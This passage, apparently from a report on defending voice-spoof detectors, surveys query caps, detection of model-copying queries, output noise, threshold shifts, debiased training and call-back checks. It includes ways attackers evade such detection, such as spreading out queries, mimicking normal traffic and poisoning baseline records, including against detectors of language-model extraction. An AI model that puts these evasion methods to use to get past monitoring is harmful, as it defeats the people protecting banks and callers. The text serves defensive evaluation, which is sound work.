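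Attackers can get around a query cap by opening more accounts. With 50 queries per account, a 20-sentence scam script would take about 24 accounts. *Caliber* cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that campaigns to copy its language models used more than 16 million queries from about 24,000 accounts. That averages roughly 670 queries per account, which an honest business customer could easily exceed. A cap works better if opening an account requires, for example, a payment or an identity check.

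Query caps do not limit the work an attacker does on an open detector. A bank that allows one attempt per call already has a very strict cap, and the remaining threat is a clip prepared elsewhere.

### Spotting suspicious queries

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts defences against copying partly by when they act. Some prevent copying, some detect it while the queries arrive, and others, such as watermarks, help an owner prove afterwards that a model is a copy. Proof of ownership helps little here, because the owner cannot inspect a copy that a fraudster keeps private. But *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that copying is often a step towards evasion, so detecting it early could prevent the later attack.

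One defence is to look for runs of similar queries, which a search tends to produce. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports detecting attacks on image classifiers after an average of 20 queries on one dataset and 45 on another, both fewer than the 60 that TAPAS needs. However, image attacks typically make small changes to the same picture, while a speech generator may change the timing and pitch of a whole sentence when one word changes. A defender could compare automatic transcripts instead of waveforms, but that would need testing.

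Legitimate users can also send similar queries. The same paper found that an earlier method, Blacklight, could not distinguish these legitimate queries from attacks. A journalist might upload six cuts of one recording, and callers to a bank often repeat the same phrases.

Another approach compares a whole batch of queries with normal traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, did this for text sent to language models. Their program converts each query into an embedding and calculates

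difference = average similarity within normal traffic + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the two.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within normal traffic, 0.70 within the new batch and 0.55 between them. The difference is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55, or 0.20. If the new batch were like normal traffic, all three averages would be about 0.60 and the difference would be near zero. The program raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold set from normal traffic alone, so the defender needs no examples of attacks.

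With batches of 1,500 queries, the program raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches. It caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% of those in which a tenth did, and 59.0% of those in which a twentieth did. It was much less effective with small batches. In a test on five of the 14 pairs of attack and normal traffic, it used batches of 100 queries and detected only 4.8% of attacks that made up a tenth of the traffic. But a service that receives 100 clips a day would need about two weeks to fill a batch of 1,500.

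Attackers who chose queries to resemble normal traffic lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70% in the hardest case, where they sent a twentieth of the queries. This also reduced their copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. A patient attacker could do more damage by getting attack queries into the record of normal traffic. When they made up 5% of that record, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%.

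None of these results comes from audio, and methods for flagging attackers don't always carry over to other kinds of data. Liu and colleagues also tried an unchanged version of PRADA, a method designed for images, on text, where it flagged 51.6% of normal users and 49.0% of attackers. *T2S* (2026) describes the difficulty of identifying malicious users as a limit on defences that alter a model's answers.

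For some services, an attacker's queries might be easier to detect when they are speech. A call centre receives calls from many different people, so thousands of clips in one synthetic voice should stand out. Detection would be harder for a public service that checks suspicious recordings, because many honest users may upload clips of the same cloned celebrity.

### Degrading the answers

Blocking an account is a harsh response to an uncertain alarm. *Caliber* offers a milder one, which is to keep serving the account but add random noise to the model's raw outputs. For a detector with two labels, its formula for the chance that the label survives reduces to

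P(same label) = Φ(g / (σ√2)),

where g is the gap between the two raw outputs, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 2, a clip with a gap of 6 keeps its label 98% of the time, one with a gap of 2 keeps it 76% of the time, and one with a gap of 0.5 keeps it only 57% of the time. The noise mostly corrupts borderline cases, which are the ones an attacker most wants to learn about.

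In the main test on images, Wang and colleagues added enough noise to a classifier's scores to lower its accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%. Copies trained on the noisy scores reached about 50% accuracy, compared with about 60% without noise. An attacker can remove the noise by sending the same picture repeatedly and averaging the answers, but this takes many more queries. With sixteen queries per picture, a copy's accuracy returned to 60.4%.

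If the service always adds the same noise to the same input, the attacker learns nothing new from exact repeats, and the copy stays at 50.3%. The attacker then needs slightly different versions of each input. These are probably easy to make with speech, since trimming a few milliseconds changes the file but hardly affects the sound. A predictor with a dozen features might be less sensitive to noise than a full copy, because it has fewer relationships to learn and can average over many clips.

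The strongest objection to using the noise in a spoofing detector is that it can let spoofs through. A spoof with a gap of 2 would normally fail, but with σ at 2 it passes 24% of the time, and at least one of ten slightly different versions passes about 94% of the time. A bank should therefore never apply such noise to the decision that controls access to an account. It could add the noise only to a score that it reports separately.

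Honest customers can also suffer if the service flags them by mistake. Wang and colleagues recommend auditing for unequal effects on different users and advise against using the method in safety-critical systems. They tested image classifiers and language models, not speech detectors.

### Moving the threshold

A stricter threshold might catch edited spoofs that score only slightly above the current one, but it cannot undo an attack that makes genuine and synthetic speech harder to separate. When Nguyen and colleagues checked this for AASIST-2 with Kokoro voices, the equal error rate rose from 32.7% before the attack, at a threshold of −3.63, to 42.9% on edited clips, at a threshold of −2.45 (higher scores favour bona fide).

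The published quartiles show that between half and three quarters of the edited spoofs would pass at the old threshold. Moving the threshold to −2.45 would let fewer through but reject 42.9% of genuine clips instead of 32.7%. To catch three quarters of the edited spoofs, an operator would need a threshold of about −0.93, which would reject even more genuine clips.

Even the 42.9% may be too low, because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The median score of the edited spoofs was −2.48, so about half of them should pass at a threshold of −2.45.

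In the simulated scam call, the commercial product API-A gave the five edited lines bona fide probabilities of 58%, 62%, 70%, 73% and 90%, so raising the threshold to 75% would have caught four of them. But a TAPAS search stops when a clip passes, so an attacker facing the stricter threshold would keep searching. The test does not show how often that would work or how many genuine clips the product would reject at that threshold.

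*FoeGlass* plots the whole distribution of scores after an attack, which helps an operator decide whether to raise the threshold. If most successful clips score just above the threshold, raising it slightly may force the attacker to make many more queries. If they score far above it, a slight increase helps the operator little.

### Removing linguistic cues from training

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the difference in wording between the two classes of ASVspoof 2019 explains the weakness. They kept only the recordings whose transcript occurs in both classes and retrained two detectors from scratch. The filtering reduced the difference in average perplexity from 27 points to 1.5, but also shrank the training set from about 25,000 clips to 4,400.

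The table compares attack success rates for Kokoro's British male voice before and after retraining.

| Detector | Original training | Shared transcripts only |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST-2 | 58.1% | 36.1% |
| RawNet2 | 1.1% | 47.2% |

Both retrained detectors remained vulnerable, so a difference in transcripts can't be the whole explanation. But the results don't show whether balancing helps, because the original rates are averages over four word-substitution programs, and Nguyen and colleagues don't state which program they used after retraining. For AASIST-2, the original rates ranged from 34.8% to 77.0% across programs, so the apparent improvement could be large or nonexistent.

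RawNet2 clearly got worse, since none of the four programs had succeeded more than 3.2% of the time before. Losing more than four fifths of the training data could explain this. A weaker tendency to label everything as spoof could too, but the researchers give no results on genuine speech for the retrained detectors. A fair comparison would retrain the same detectors on 4,400 clips chosen at random, with the same share of spoofs, and attack both versions with the same program.

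Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal*, kept all the training data and tried to make the detector ignore the wording. To check ASVspoof 5 for bias, they first sorted its training clips into 32 groups by linguistic content. Most groups contained only spoofs, so a detector could learn to identify spoofs by their sentences instead of by signs of synthesis.

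Their method begins with a "teacher" network that learns to identify 10,300 phrases from about 158,000 recordings. The detector then trains on two tasks at once. One part labels clips as bona fide or spoof, and another tries to reproduce the teacher's description of the phrase. Both parts use the same speech encoder, but the training reverses the signal that the phrase task sends back to it. In effect, the encoder learns to minimise

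spoofing error − c × phrase error,

where c sets the strength of the second term. The encoder therefore keeps information that reveals synthesis and discards information that reveals the phrase. Because this could also remove useful acoustic cues, the researchers added a bottleneck that limits how much information passes through the phrase branch, so that the training removes mainly the dominant linguistic cues.

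They trained on ASVspoof 5 and tested on nine other English datasets, using one threshold for all of them, as an operator would.

| Version | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.67% |
| Bottleneck only | 11.83% |
| Linguistic suppression only | 9.56% |
| Both | 8.72% |

On ASVspoof 5, the full method had an error rate of 5.26%, worse than the 3.30% to 4.33% of four leading challenge entries. On ASVspoof 2019, its error rate was 4.07%, compared with 16% to 27% for those entries. One would expect this pattern if the method did not rely on cues that work only on ASVspoof 5.

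The result is promising for ordinary use, but Dao and colleagues did not test a transcript attack. Good accuracy on ordinary clips doesn't guarantee resistance to such an attack, as the TAPAS experiments with AASIST-2 showed. Even a detector that completely ignored meaning could miss a spoof after its transcript was changed, because the new words sound different.

### Training on attacks

A more direct defence is to train the detector on clips from known attacks. Retraining on *FoeGlass* clips greatly reduced errors on ordinary synthetic speech, though the test included no new attack.

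Serrano and colleagues tested this defence more thoroughly on face images. They retrained five detectors on images altered by three attacks, using all five architectures as surrogates. On images from the training dataset, retraining cut the success rate of attacks built on a different architecture from 68.7% to 6.2%. On images from another dataset, retraining gave no protection, with the success rate going from 55.8% to 57.0%.

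Some narrower versions backfired. Detectors trained on a single simple attack were fooled 66.0% of the time on the other dataset. Their accuracy on unaltered images barely changed, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. A speech vendor that uses this defence should repeat the attacks on recordings from a source not used in training.

### Testing before and after a defence

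Testers should attack the detector through several different surrogates and report the worst result as well as the average. In the 60-detector study of face images by Mamede and colleagues, choosing the best of many surrogates for each image gave a far higher success rate than the average surrogate did. An invented speech test shows how an average can hide a weakness (attack success rates in per cent):

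| Surrogate | Voice A | Voice B | Voice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Second | 4 | 61 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 8 | 5 |

An attacker who uses the second surrogate with voice B succeeds 61% of the time, even though the average is 10%, which a vendor might advertise as good protection. Results for each detector-voice pair let buyers see this weakness and let the vendor fix it. The worst result in a large table will partly reflect luck, so the tester should repeat that test on new clips before publishing the result.

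The report should also give the number of clips and queries behind each figure. If no attack succeeds in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 3%. An attack that needs 5,000 queries may be impractical against a bank's telephone line but realistic against a web service with free accounts.

Testers should count usable evasions separately from label changes, as *MixedTruth* does. They should also apply the same checks to the clips before the attack, because otherwise a poor speech recogniser can make the detector look safer than it is.

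Every test needs genuine speech, because a detector can resist attacks by rejecting nearly everyone, as one of the commercial products almost did. The genuine recordings should include calls over poor telephone lines, non-native speakers and people who stutter. A vendor that changes a threshold or retrains a model should publish both error rates again.

Finally, the attacker in the test should know about the defence. If a service returns noisy scores, the tester should try averaging them. If it looks for similar queries, the tester should spread them out.

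### Checks that don't rely on the audio

A bank can hang up and call the customer back on a number already in its records. Even a perfect voice clone is then not enough, because the fraudster also has to control the customer's phone. An employee who receives an urgent request for money from a senior manager can call the manager back in the same way. In the 2019 case, a call to the real manager might well have prevented the transfer of €220,000.

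Calling the customer back takes time, and it fails if a fraudster has taken over the phone number or if staff accept a new number from the caller. It also doesn't help when a fraudster persuades the real customer to make the payment. For large transfers, a bank can add a waiting period or require approval from a second person. These measures inconvenience honest customers, so a detector is still useful for deciding which calls need them.

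A high bona fide score should not let a caller skip the call-back, because an attacker who deceives the detector would then defeat both protections. It is safer to require a call-back for every risky transaction, and for other transactions when the score is low.

Journalists also need independent checks because a detector might correctly label a recording bona fide even though someone has attached a false date or place to it. *MixedTruth* explicitly states that its detector cannot establish this kind of deception. A reporter has to find the original source, ask the speaker and compare the recording with other evidence.
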